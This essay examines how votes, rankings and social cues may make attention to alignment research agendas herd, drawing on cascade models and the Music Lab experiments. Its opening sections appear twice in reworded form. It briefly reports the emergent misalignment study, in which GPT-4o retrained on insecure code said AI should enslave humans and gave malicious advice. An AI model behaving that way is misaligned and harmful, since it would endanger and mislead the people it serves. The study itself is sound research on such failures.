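# How social influence and popularity feedback shape which alignment research gets attention

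## What does it mean for attention in alignment research to herd?

AI alignment researchers work on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do. They divide this work into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and followers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. AI control researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Scalable oversight concerns how people can supervise systems that outperform them, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goals and agency are. Arb Research's yearly review of technical safety work lists dozens more, from monitoring a model's written reasoning to deleting dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

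These agendas compete for readers, recruits and money, and some attract far more than others. One possible reason is herding, in which researchers may choose an agenda because others chose it, beyond what their own evidence supports. Popularity alone doesn't prove herding, since a good agenda would also be popular. Herding is possible only if readers can see something of other people's choices when they come across a piece of work, and in alignment they can see a good deal.

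### How a result reaches its readers

Much alignment research is shared outside journals. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post and comment. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Researchers also share ideas through talks, half-public documents and instant messages, where outsiders cannot follow them.

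The finding known as emergent misalignment reached readers through most of the public routes. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and that the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. They released a preprint and posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, with a link to a Twitter thread.

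Each post on LessWrong shows its karma, the net weighted votes it has received. The front page ranks posts by karma and age, according to the site's FAQ, so posts with higher karma stay near the top for longer. Moderators also mark about three posts a week as "Curated", which gives them a star and sends them to an email list. That list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them open the message. Work from the Alignment Forum, which the same team runs, shows an omega symbol and a second karma score. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a user objected that the site prints a comment's author, karma and agreement score above the text, so readers learn what others think before they can form a view.

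On Twitter, the signals are likes, reposts and the standing of whoever shares the thread. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told the news outlet Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference. His remarks appear in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in support of the point that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends on likes. Blogs bring research to more readers. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the abstract of the emergent misalignment paper on the day of the forum post, and to a regular reader of such a blog, quoting a paper amounts to recommending it.

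In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning listed the paper as an "Oral" and a "Spotlight Poster", labels that only a small minority of accepted papers receive. *Nature* received a manuscript in April 2025 and published it in January 2026. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect had drawn considerable attention and cites a string of follow-up studies. At least four of those studies went online as preprints in June 2025, so their researchers must have started before the conference talk and long before the journal's decision, when they had the paper itself and the early public reaction to go on.

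Courses then took up the work. In their write-up of the first week of a Harvard course on AI safety, Chooi, Siwek and Wang report that the preparatory homework was to replicate one of those June follow-ups. The training organisation BlueDot Impact put the *Nature* paper on the programme of a reading club, and its *AI Safety Evals* page introduces the paper as one of the foundational studies of the subject. Newcomers on a course see no vote count, but they can infer from the reading list that someone thought the work worth an hour. The last signal in the chain is the citation count, which academic search engines show beside a paper's title.

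### More than anyone can read

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the best recent count of the field's growth. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 34 papers on AI safety in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted), 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The conferences nearly tripled in size, from 6,946 papers to 20,160, so the share of safety papers is a better measure of interest than the number. That share rose about thirteenfold.

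The absolute numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and left out general research on reliability. Their definition is a little broader than alignment as defined above, because it includes defences against misuse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a still broader definition and found 2,874 purely safety papers at twelve conferences over the same years, compared with Silva and Oduro's 2,182, even though their data lacked the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications paper by paper and found that only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety met Silva and Oduro's definition. They also concede that their weakest label is the one that decides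 whether safety is central enough for a paper to count. The direction of the trend is not in doubt, though. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a survey of AI topics over the same six years, also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness, in both papers and citations.

These conference counts exclude forum posts and preprints that never reached a conference. Kirchner and colleagues did count forum posts and preprints, and found a rise from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022.

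The 1,282 conference papers of 2025 come to about 25 a week. A researcher who read one carefully every working day would get through a fifth of them and have no time left for the forums or for research. Even a digest can be too long. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry of its latest review and left out whole areas such as misuse and policy, but the review still has some 800 links, and Arb calls it too long to read. So readers have to decide what to open before they know what is in it. In a reply to *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, one LessWrong user reported reading perhaps a tenth of what scrolls past, and said that whether a comment stands at +2 or +35 makes a huge difference to whether it seems worth reading. I find it hard to see what readers without any such filter could do except pick at random.

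## What does it mean for attention in alignment research to herd?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do. Researchers divide it into agendas, which are lines of research with their own problem, methods and followers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. AI control researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goals and agency are. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical safety work, lists dozens more agendas, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and deleting dangerous knowledge from a model after training.

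These agendas compete for readers, recruits and money, and some attract far more than others. This may be partly because researchers herd, meaning that they favor an agenda because others chose it, more than their own evidence supports. Popularity doesn't prove herding, since a good agenda would also attract people. But herding requires researchers to see what others have chosen, and in alignment they can see much of it.

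### How a result reaches its readers

Much alignment research is shared outside journals. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post and comment. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Researchers also share ideas through talks, half-public documents and instant messages, which outsiders cannot easily follow.

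The finding called emergent misalignment was publicized through most of the public channels. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. They released a preprint, posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, and directed readers there to a Twitter thread.

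Readers of a post on LessWrong see its karma, the net weighted votes it has received. According to the LessWrong FAQ, the front page ranks posts by karma and age, so a post that collects votes stays near the top for longer. Each week the moderators also mark about three posts as "Curated", which gives them a star and sends them to an email list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Work from the Alignment Forum, which the same team runs, shows an omega symbol and a second karma score. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a user objected that the site prints a comment's author, karma and agreement score above the text, so readers learn what others think before they can form their own view.

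On Twitter, the signals are likes, reposts and the standing of whoever shares the thread. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. Blogs also spread work. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the abstract of the emergent misalignment paper on the day of the forum post, and regular readers of a blog like his have reason to take such a quotation as a recommendation.

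Conferences give some papers labels of distinction. In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Betley and colleagues an oral presentation and a "Spotlight Poster", which most accepted papers do not get. The journal *Nature* received a manuscript in April 2025 and published it in January 2026 as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. By then there were several follow-up studies to cite, some by other groups and some by the same team. At least four of these had gone online as preprints in June 2025, before the conference talk and long before the journal's decision. The researchers who wrote them had the original paper and the early public reaction to go on.

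The work then spread to courses. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, in their write-up of the first week of a Harvard course on AI safety, report that the preparatory homework was to replicate one of those June follow-ups. A reading club run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact took up the *Nature* paper, which BlueDot Impact describes on its *AI Safety Evals* page as one of the foundational studies of the subject. A newcomer on a course may see no vote count, but can infer from the reading list that someone thought the work worth an hour of study. Later papers then cite the result, and academic search engines show the citation count beside the title.

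### More than anyone can read

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 34 papers on AI safety in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The total number of accepted papers nearly tripled over the period, from 6,946 to 20,160, so the share on AI safety is the better measure of interest. That share rose about thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

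The absolute numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems and left out general research on reliability. They found 2,182 papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition and found 2,874 purely safety papers at twelve conferences over the same years, even though their data lacked the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications paper by paper, they had classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. The direction of the trend is much more certain. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a survey of AI topics over the same six years, also reports that safety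 and robustness grew fastest, in citations as well as papers.

The conference counts leave out forum posts and preprints that never reached a conference. Kirchner and colleagues counted both and found that the number per year rose from fewer than 20 to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022.

The 1,282 conference papers of 2025 come to about 25 a week. A researcher who carefully read one every working day would get through a fifth of them, before reading any forum posts. Digests help only partly. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its third annual review and left out whole areas such as misuse and policy, but the review still has some 800 links, and Arb concedes that it is too long to read.

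Readers have to decide what to open before they know what is in it. In a reply to *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, one LessWrong user said they read perhaps a tenth of what scrolls past, and that a score of +35 rather than +2 makes a huge difference to whether a comment seems worth reading. Filtering by author or institution instead of votes would not solve the problem, because a reputation also reflects what other people thought.

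### Influence, herding and inequality

Attention is the time and effort that readers and researchers give to a piece of work. Views, votes, citations and follow-up studies measure different parts of it: a view may take a minute and a follow-up study half a year. Social influence is the effect that knowing other people's choices has on one's own choice. Popularity feedback is the loop in which attention makes work more visible or more credible, which brings it more attention. Karma can do both, since it keeps a post on the front page and shows readers that others approved of it.

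People herd when they converge on a choice because others made it, to a greater extent than their own evidence supports. Social influence is broader. It includes, for example, a reader who opens a post because of its karma, then checks the argument and decides that it fails. Other people's votes affected what this reader read, but not what the reader concluded. Herding can last indefinitely, whereas a fad is a rise and fall in attention that is larger than the evidence for and against a topic justifies. For example, an agenda might gain followers without a new result and lose them without a refutation.

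Path dependence means that the outcome depends on early, possibly accidental events. If two equally good posts appear in the same week and one gets ten votes in its first hour because a well-known researcher happened to be online, popularity feedback could make that early lead last.

To say how unevenly attention falls, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all items get the same, to nearly 1, when one item gets everything. Take five papers that share 100 readers, with 50, 25, 15, 5 and 5 readers each. Five papers make ten pairs. Add up the gaps in readership within all ten pairs, which gives 220, and divide by the number of papers times the total number of readers:

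G = 220 / (5 × 100) = 0.44

If five papers have 20 readers each, every gap is zero and so is G. If one paper gets all 100 readers, four of the pairs have a gap of 100 and G is 400/500, or 0.8, the highest possible value for five papers. For n papers the maximum is 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 when n is large.

Kirchner and colleagues applied the Gini coefficient to output rather than attention. They sorted articles into five clusters by their text and computed the coefficient for articles per researcher in each cluster. In the cluster on the conceptual foundations of alignment, a few people wrote a disproportionate share, and one name appears on 154 of the 988 articles. A high Gini coefficient does not show whether the best items received the most attention. Swapping the readers of the best and worst of the five papers, for example, would leave G at 0.44.

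### Three explanations of a crowded agenda

Safety papers at conferences do cluster around a few topics. In the count by Silva and Oduro, 72% of them concern interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or the training methods that make models behave. Two papers in six years had AI control as their main subject. Agent foundations produced roughly as many papers in 2025 as in 2020 (about eight and six, calculated from the percentages), but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other agendas grew. Even this difference in growth may partly reflect the count's focus on conferences, since theorists tend to publish on forums.

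Such a pattern could arise because readers judged the same evidence alike. Emergent misalignment may be an example. Betley and colleagues report that GPT-4o retrained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had asked for. Other groups then produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A researcher could well have found these results worth following up without ever seeing a vote count.

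People may also benefit from working on the same topic as others, whatever they think of it. Betley and colleagues published their code and data, and other groups found the effect in models small enough to study with little compute, so a newcomer could start at once and compare results with many others. Career incentives also favor working on the same topic. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the sentiments of the leaders of Anthropic, an AI company, and of associated grantmakers. It also quotes the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who jokingly wrote in 2024 that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

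Researchers may instead have copied one another, taking an agenda's popularity as a sign of its worth and giving it more weight than they would have from their own reading alone. Transformer's article raises this worry about a community whose funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, where groupthink can be mistaken for truth. The article describes conditions that would make copying easy, but it doesn't measure how much copying happens.

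Experiments could help show whether researchers chose the same agenda because they judged the evidence alike, copied each other, or stood to gain. One experiment would give them the same papers with votes, names and labels removed. Their choices should still agree if they had judged the evidence alike, but scatter if they had copied. Another would test for gain by offering equal funding and credit for work on any agenda, then measuring how many researchers leave the popular one. Asking researchers privately might also help, because someone who joined for the job can admit to doubts, whereas someone who copied may sincerely believe the agenda is the best one.

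Another test is to repeat the process several times from the same starting point, as the Music Lab experiment did with songs by placing listeners in separate groups. If merit decides, the same agenda should win every time. Different winners would point to path dependence but wouldn't establish copying, because researchers who benefit from working on the same agenda as others would also converge on different agendas depending on who started first. To isolate copying, the experimenter would also have to hold the rewards fixed.

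Nobody can observe how much attention the emergent misalignment paper would have received in 2025 without the thread, the front page and the oral presentation, and nobody has a measure of its merit that is independent of the attention it received. Even the evidence people had in common is suspect, because votes and recommendations helped determine which evidence that was. Timing is only of limited help in telling whether attention followed new findings or other people's attention, because each follow-up in June 2025 gave readers more reason to believe in the effect and also showed them that the topic was attracting more work.

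## Why would careful readers copy one another?

Readers can follow the crowd without being lazy or timid. In two economic models published in 1992, people copy one another even though they all reason correctly and want only to be right. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint. All the hints are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that hint, which cancels out her own hint for B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have chosen A whichever hint she had, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice and are in the same position as she was. All hundred eat at A, although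 their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this kind of run an informational cascade, in which each person rationally ignores private evidence and follows those who chose before. Banerjee's examples include researchers who pick a "hot" topic. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a scientific theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, because even physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory.

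### Three readers and an agenda

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to join an agenda, which is equally likely to be promising or not. Each reads a little and forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. They see earlier researchers' decisions but not their impressions, and anyone who thinks the agenda is as likely to be promising as not decides by flipping a coin.

Ana goes first and joins because her impression is favourable. Ben can infer her impression from her choice. If his own is favourable too, he joins. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he flips a coin.

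Chloe sees that both have joined, but can't tell whether Ben was persuaded or lucky with his coin. If the agenda is promising, the chance that both join is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

and if it is not, the chance is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

By Bayes' rule, before consulting her own impression Chloe should give the agenda a probability of 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. Now suppose that her impression is unfavourable. She would get such an impression 30% of the time if the agenda were promising and 70% of the time if it were not, so the probability falls to

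(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57

That is still above one half, so Chloe joins despite her unfavourable impression. She would also have joined with a favourable one, so the next reader learns nothing from her decision and faces the same problem, as does every reader after that.

Two refusals start a cascade in the other direction by the same arithmetic. If Ana and Ben disagree, their impressions cancel out and Chloe decides as if she were first. A pair disagrees only 21% of the time, so the chance of ten readers deciding without starting a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. Of the cascades that do start, 0.595 / 0.79, or just over 75%, go the right way. The crowd therefore ends up wrong just under 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a reader who relies on a private impression alone.

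Each follower benefits slightly from copying, but the group loses the information in the impressions that followers never share. If eleven readers pooled their impressions, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and with more readers the figure would approach certainty. In a cascade, even a thousand followers add no evidence to what the first few choices revealed. The outcome also depends on the order of the impressions. With two favourable and two unfavourable impressions, everyone joins if the favourable ones come first, and everyone refuses if they come last.

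A respected first reader can make the crowd less accurate. If everybody knows that Ana is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the others, Ben defers to her when they disagree instead of flipping a coin, and so does everyone else. The crowd is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%.

### What a cascade needs and what breaks it

The followers must see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. If they could see the evidence, enough bad impressions would eventually change the crowd's choice, even if the first few impressions happened to be good.

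The options must also be coarse. Ana could only join or refuse, so her choice was the same whether she was fairly sure or very sure. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculated what happens when people can choose a position between 0 and 1 that reflects their confidence. With signals that are right 70% of the time, going from three possible positions to five cuts the crowd's typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. With signals that are right only 51% of the time, even 49 positions are no better than three. Career decisions in research are coarse, since a doctoral student can hardly divide a thesis among agendas in proportion to their confidence in each.

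Finally, the copying lasts only if nobody in the queue has near-conclusive evidence. A reader who has such evidence will act on it instead of copying, and others will follow if they can tell that the reader has it.

Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. Chloe's doubts left her at 57%, so a negative public result that was only 60% reliable would make a doubting reader refuse. Readers with favourable impressions would still join, so choices would become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the benefit of public evidence when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the crowd settles on the right choice 81% of the time. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, each no more reliable than a private one, the figure rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%.

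The same fragility can produce fads. In another of their examples, private signals are right 90% of the time, and after the hundredth person there is a 5% chance that the better option has changed. The crowd reverses its choice more than 9% of the time, because the possibility of a change leads people to rely on their own noisy signals again. A research agenda could lose its followers this way even if it had not got worse.

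Their most detailed real case is tonsillectomy. Doctors performed it on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938, the rate was half the national average in some English regions and three times the average in others, and no one could find any cause except differences in medical opinion. A cascade would explain that pattern, but so would doctors learning from the same local teachers.

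All this assumes that followers know how little evidence there is behind a crowd's choice. In models by Eyster and Rabin and by Bohren, described in the 2021 review, people instead overestimate how independent earlier choices were. Their confidence then grows with every new follower, and they can become almost certain of something false. A reader who treats a karma of 200 as 200 separate judgements is making this mistake, and weak contrary evidence will not change their mind.

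### Does open argument prevent cascades?

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, people publish their reasons at length and others object in the comments. This removes the most important condition in cascade theory, that people see others' choices but not their reasons. A good objection is also the kind of public evidence that breaks a cascade. Cascades in the strict sense should therefore be rare and short among specialists who read one another's arguments.

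But votes come without reasons, and someone who reads about an agenda and decides against it seldom writes a post to say so. Reasons also take time to read, and in the theory even a little effort can be enough to stop people from reading them. Once Ben has seen Ana join, he puts the agenda's chances at 70%. His own reading could at worst bring him back to even odds, where joining is no worse than refusing. Reading can't improve his decision, so he skips it if it takes any effort. Everyone after him does the same, and the whole crowd ends up relying on Ana's impression. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, wrong cascades can also persist when it takes a little effort to ask predecessors what they believe. Even if people learn the previous person's private evidence without any effort, a wrong cascade can last forever if that is the only evidence passed on.

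Unlike Ben, many real researchers read out of curiosity, and academia rewards whoever finds something first. Banerjee considered such a reward and found that it weakens herding without removing it. People with no evidence of their own still follow others, and once enough of them have done so, informed people may follow too, ignoring their own evidence and giving up the chance of a larger reward.

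Readers can also see when someone writes a follow-up paper, but not when someone decides against writing one. The 2021 review describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see only how many others adopted something and don't know how many people chose before them. In that model, people can follow one another into adopting something but never into rejecting it. Dates change this, because a reader who sees an old post with few votes can infer that many people passed it over.

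Forums therefore come closest to the conditions for a cascade when people decide which posts to open, or when newcomers choose a field before reading its arguments.

### Other reasons to follow

Careers give people a motive to follow others even when they trust their own judgement more. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information because they care about their reputation in the labour market. They argued that this happens only if able managers tend to receive the same signals, so that agreeing with a colleague looks like ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that the same model produces herding without this assumption, except in degenerate cases. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate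 them from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality. A junior alignment researcher could have either motive if grantmakers judge applicants partly by whether they agree with people the grantmakers already trust. New evidence against an agenda might not persuade such a researcher to leave it, because they may have doubted it all along.

Researchers may also benefit from working on the same topic as others, such as by sharing tools. Bikhchandani and colleagues add a small bonus for each predecessor who made the same choice and subtract one for each who chose otherwise. Ben then follows Ana whatever his own impression, without needing to flip a coin, and so does everyone after him. Crowding has the opposite effect. Suppose that each predecessor on a topic reduces a newcomer's benefit from choosing it by a tenth of the value of being right. Once the better topic is more than ten people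 ahead, even newcomers who are sure it is better will choose the other one.

The effect of adding followers helps to distinguish these motives from a cascade. As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued in 1992, a bandwagon sustained by shared benefits or penalties for dissent becomes harder to break as it grows, while a cascade of rational followers is as easy to break after a million people as after two.

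Ranking can concentrate attention on a few posts even if readers infer nothing from other people's choices. A reader who opens only the top five posts on a page and judges them strictly on merit isn't copying anyone, but can vote only for posts that earlier votes put there. Hiding the vote counts while keeping the same order would stop a cascade but not this effect. The two are hard to separate in practice. Duan, Gu and Whinston, whose study the 2021 review cites, found that downloads of free software from the site CNET fell steeply as a program's popularity rank fell. They favoured cascades over several rival explanations, but a high rank both suggests quality and saves users from scrolling.

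### When a slight majority is enough

In the simple cascade model a bad outcome is always possible, yet in several experiments crowds corrected themselves. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, looked for a condition that separates the two cases. In their model, people choose in turn between two options and know what share of earlier people chose each. The difference in quality, d, is the gap between the options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular. If 55% of people would then choose the better option and 45% the worse one, d is 0.10. The marginal majority effect, M, is the jump in an option's chances when its share goes from just under half to just over half. The worse option can keep a majority for good if

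M > d

Suppose that M is 0.20. The worse option attracts 45% of newcomers when past choices are tied, and half of the jump lies above that level, so with a slight majority it attracts 45% + 10% = 55%. If it has 51% of past choices, its overall share then grows. If M is only 0.06, it attracts 48% of newcomers and loses its lead. If a larger majority attracts no more newcomers than a slight one, the option's share in the first case settles near 55%, so one option can stay ahead without taking everything.

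Such lock-in is always possible when M > d, but it can also occur when M is not greater than d, if influence grows steeply enough with the size of the majority. To test this condition, Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three experiments that had run the same choices in several separate groups. One asked Americans whether they agreed with political statements and told them which party's supporters had agreed more so far. Another used trivia and puzzles, and the third used matters of taste such as paintings. The less appealing option finished with a majority in at least one group for 27 of the 28 items where M exceeded d, and for 5 of the other 29.

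The political statements produced lock-in in 19 of 20 cases. The seven questions of taste produced none, even though the experimenter had given the less popular option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10 in one of the two groups. Among the trivia and puzzles, the jump was largest for geometry questions, which required expertise, and smallest for visual puzzles that anyone could attempt. People seem to rely on a majority most when they can't judge for themselves, as when they read outside their own specialty.

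In these results, "quality" means only what people choose when they can't see others' choices, and on a trivia question the less popular answer could be the correct one. Some of the majorities might also have reversed if the groups had been larger. Alignment researchers choose among dozens of agendas, and no display shows them which one has just passed 50%. Gelastopoulos and colleagues regard the marginal majority effect as a special case of the jump that occurs when one item overtakes another in a ranking. A ranking is closer to what a forum's front page shows, but nobody has yet extended the condition to many options.

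## What happens in experiments when people can see what is popular?

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how a visible count of other people's choices affects a song's success. In the winter of 2004–05, 14,341 people, most of them under 25, visited the study's website, Music Lab, which offered free songs by 48 bands they had almost certainly never heard of. Most cascade models offer two options, but Music Lab offered a long list, as a forum does.

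### Eight histories of the same songs

Visitors picked a song from the menu, listened to it, gave it one to five stars and decided whether to download it. They could then go back and try another, but the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none.

The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and nobody could see the counts of another world.

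Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in a different random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to overlook.

A song's share of downloads in the independent condition was the measure of its quality, so "quality" again means only what people choose when they can't see others' choices.

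The experiment used parallel worlds because one history can't show how much of a success was luck. Suppose a song finishes first in one world, with 15% of all downloads, and far down the list in another. Both worlds had the same songs, the same start and interchangeable listeners, so the song's merits can't explain the difference. Someone who saw only the first world would see wide agreement that the song is good, and could easily find reasons for it. The more people see of each other's choices, the more they seem to agree and the more inevitable the winner looks.

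To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues calculated the gap in each song's share of downloads between each of the 28 pairs of the eight worlds. Unpredictability, U, is the average of these gaps over all 48 songs. Some gap would arise by chance even without social influence, so they also split the independent visitors into two random halves a thousand times and measured the gaps between the halves.

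They published the values of U and the Gini coefficient only as charts. *Of Songs and Men*, by the physicists Borghesi and Bouchaud, gives approximate figures. In *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, the economists Ormerod and Glass (2009) used the public data to calculate the most popular song's share of downloads.

| What visitors saw | Gini coefficient | Unpredictability (U) | Share of the top song |
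|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 0.22 | 0.0045 | 3.6% and 4.9% |
| Counts, random order | 0.35 | 0.008 | 5.4% to 9.7% |
| Counts, most popular first | 0.50 | 0.013 | 12.8% to 19.3% |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. A U of 0.013 means that a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between two ranked worlds, more than half the average share. Chance alone produced a gap of 0.45 points. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition.

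Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Early leads also mattered, at least when the list was ranked. Ormerod and Glass found that in four of the eight ranked worlds, the winning song was already alone in the lead after about 5% of the downloads, when it had been downloaded only 7 to 13 times.

The stronger effect in the second experiment has more than one possible cause, because the ranked list changed both the order of the songs and how noticeable the counts were. The share of visitors who were female also rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this made a substantial difference. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which reports a later variant of Music Lab, reviews attempts to separate order from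 counts. In one of them, Hogg and Lerman found that an item's position had twice the impact of social influence. Another Music Lab experiment, in a supervised computer lab, found no evidence of social influence.

It is also unclear whether the differences between worlds would have lasted. Salganik and colleagues saw little change in U as more people arrived, and inferred that a larger experiment would probably have given similar results. Borghesi and Bouchaud fitted a model in which very large worlds all end up alike unless the strength of social influence exceeds about 0.29. They estimated that strength at 0.17 in the first experiment, which used a random-order menu, and 0.30 in the second, which used a ranked one. If they are right, the worlds in the first experiment differed only because 700 visitors were too few for early accidents to average out. Those in the second were close to the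 threshold above which differences would persist however many people took part.

### Turning the chart upside down

In Music Lab, good songs often became popular early. In 2008, Salganik and Watts reported a follow-up with 12,207 participants that tested what would happen if the chart was false. They let people download songs for a while and then, in two worlds, swapped the download counts. The most popular song got the least popular song's count and moved to the bottom of the list, the second most popular swapped with the second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. Later visitors saw the false chart, and their own downloads were added to it.

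Most songs that the false ranking moved up got more downloads than they would have otherwise, and most that it moved down got fewer. But the very best songs recovered. Visitors to the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because many of them tried what was at the top, didn't like it and left.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) studied this recovery in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and its lead shrank in all 20, in both worlds. Even the song that had fallen from first place to last was catching up. Among the second half of the visitors after the swap, it got 99 downloads in one world, compared with 58 for the song that had taken its place, and 75 compared with 74 in the other. The experiment ended before all the better songs' totals had caught up.

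A list of 48 songs is short enough for a determined visitor to scroll to the bottom. With a thousand songs, the best one might have had no listeners to move it up the list.

### A single vote

Music Lab's visitors saw counts that could reach into the hundreds, but a much smaller signal can be enough to sway people. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a real news site where users vote on one another's comments. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, MIT News reports in *How online ratings affect your judgment*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers picked comments at random and gave 4,049 an upvote and 1,942 a downvote as soon as they appeared. They left the rest alone for comparison.

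The first person to see a comment given a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too. Users didn't correct the false vote, and the effect accumulated, so these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

Downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two roughly cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry would make more sense if the site's users were generally inclined to upvote.

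In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) explains that fake upvotes and fake downvotes both drew attention to comments and led to more voting. But the team found little sign that the fake votes brought in a different kind of voter. Instead, the same groups of users gave a different proportion of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion about the comments.

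The effect also depended on the topic. Upvotes caused herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers detected none on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The data can't establish that people herd less on technical subjects, where there is more to check, since "fun" isn't a technical subject. The economist Matthew Jackson told MIT News that the cause of the difference is an open question.

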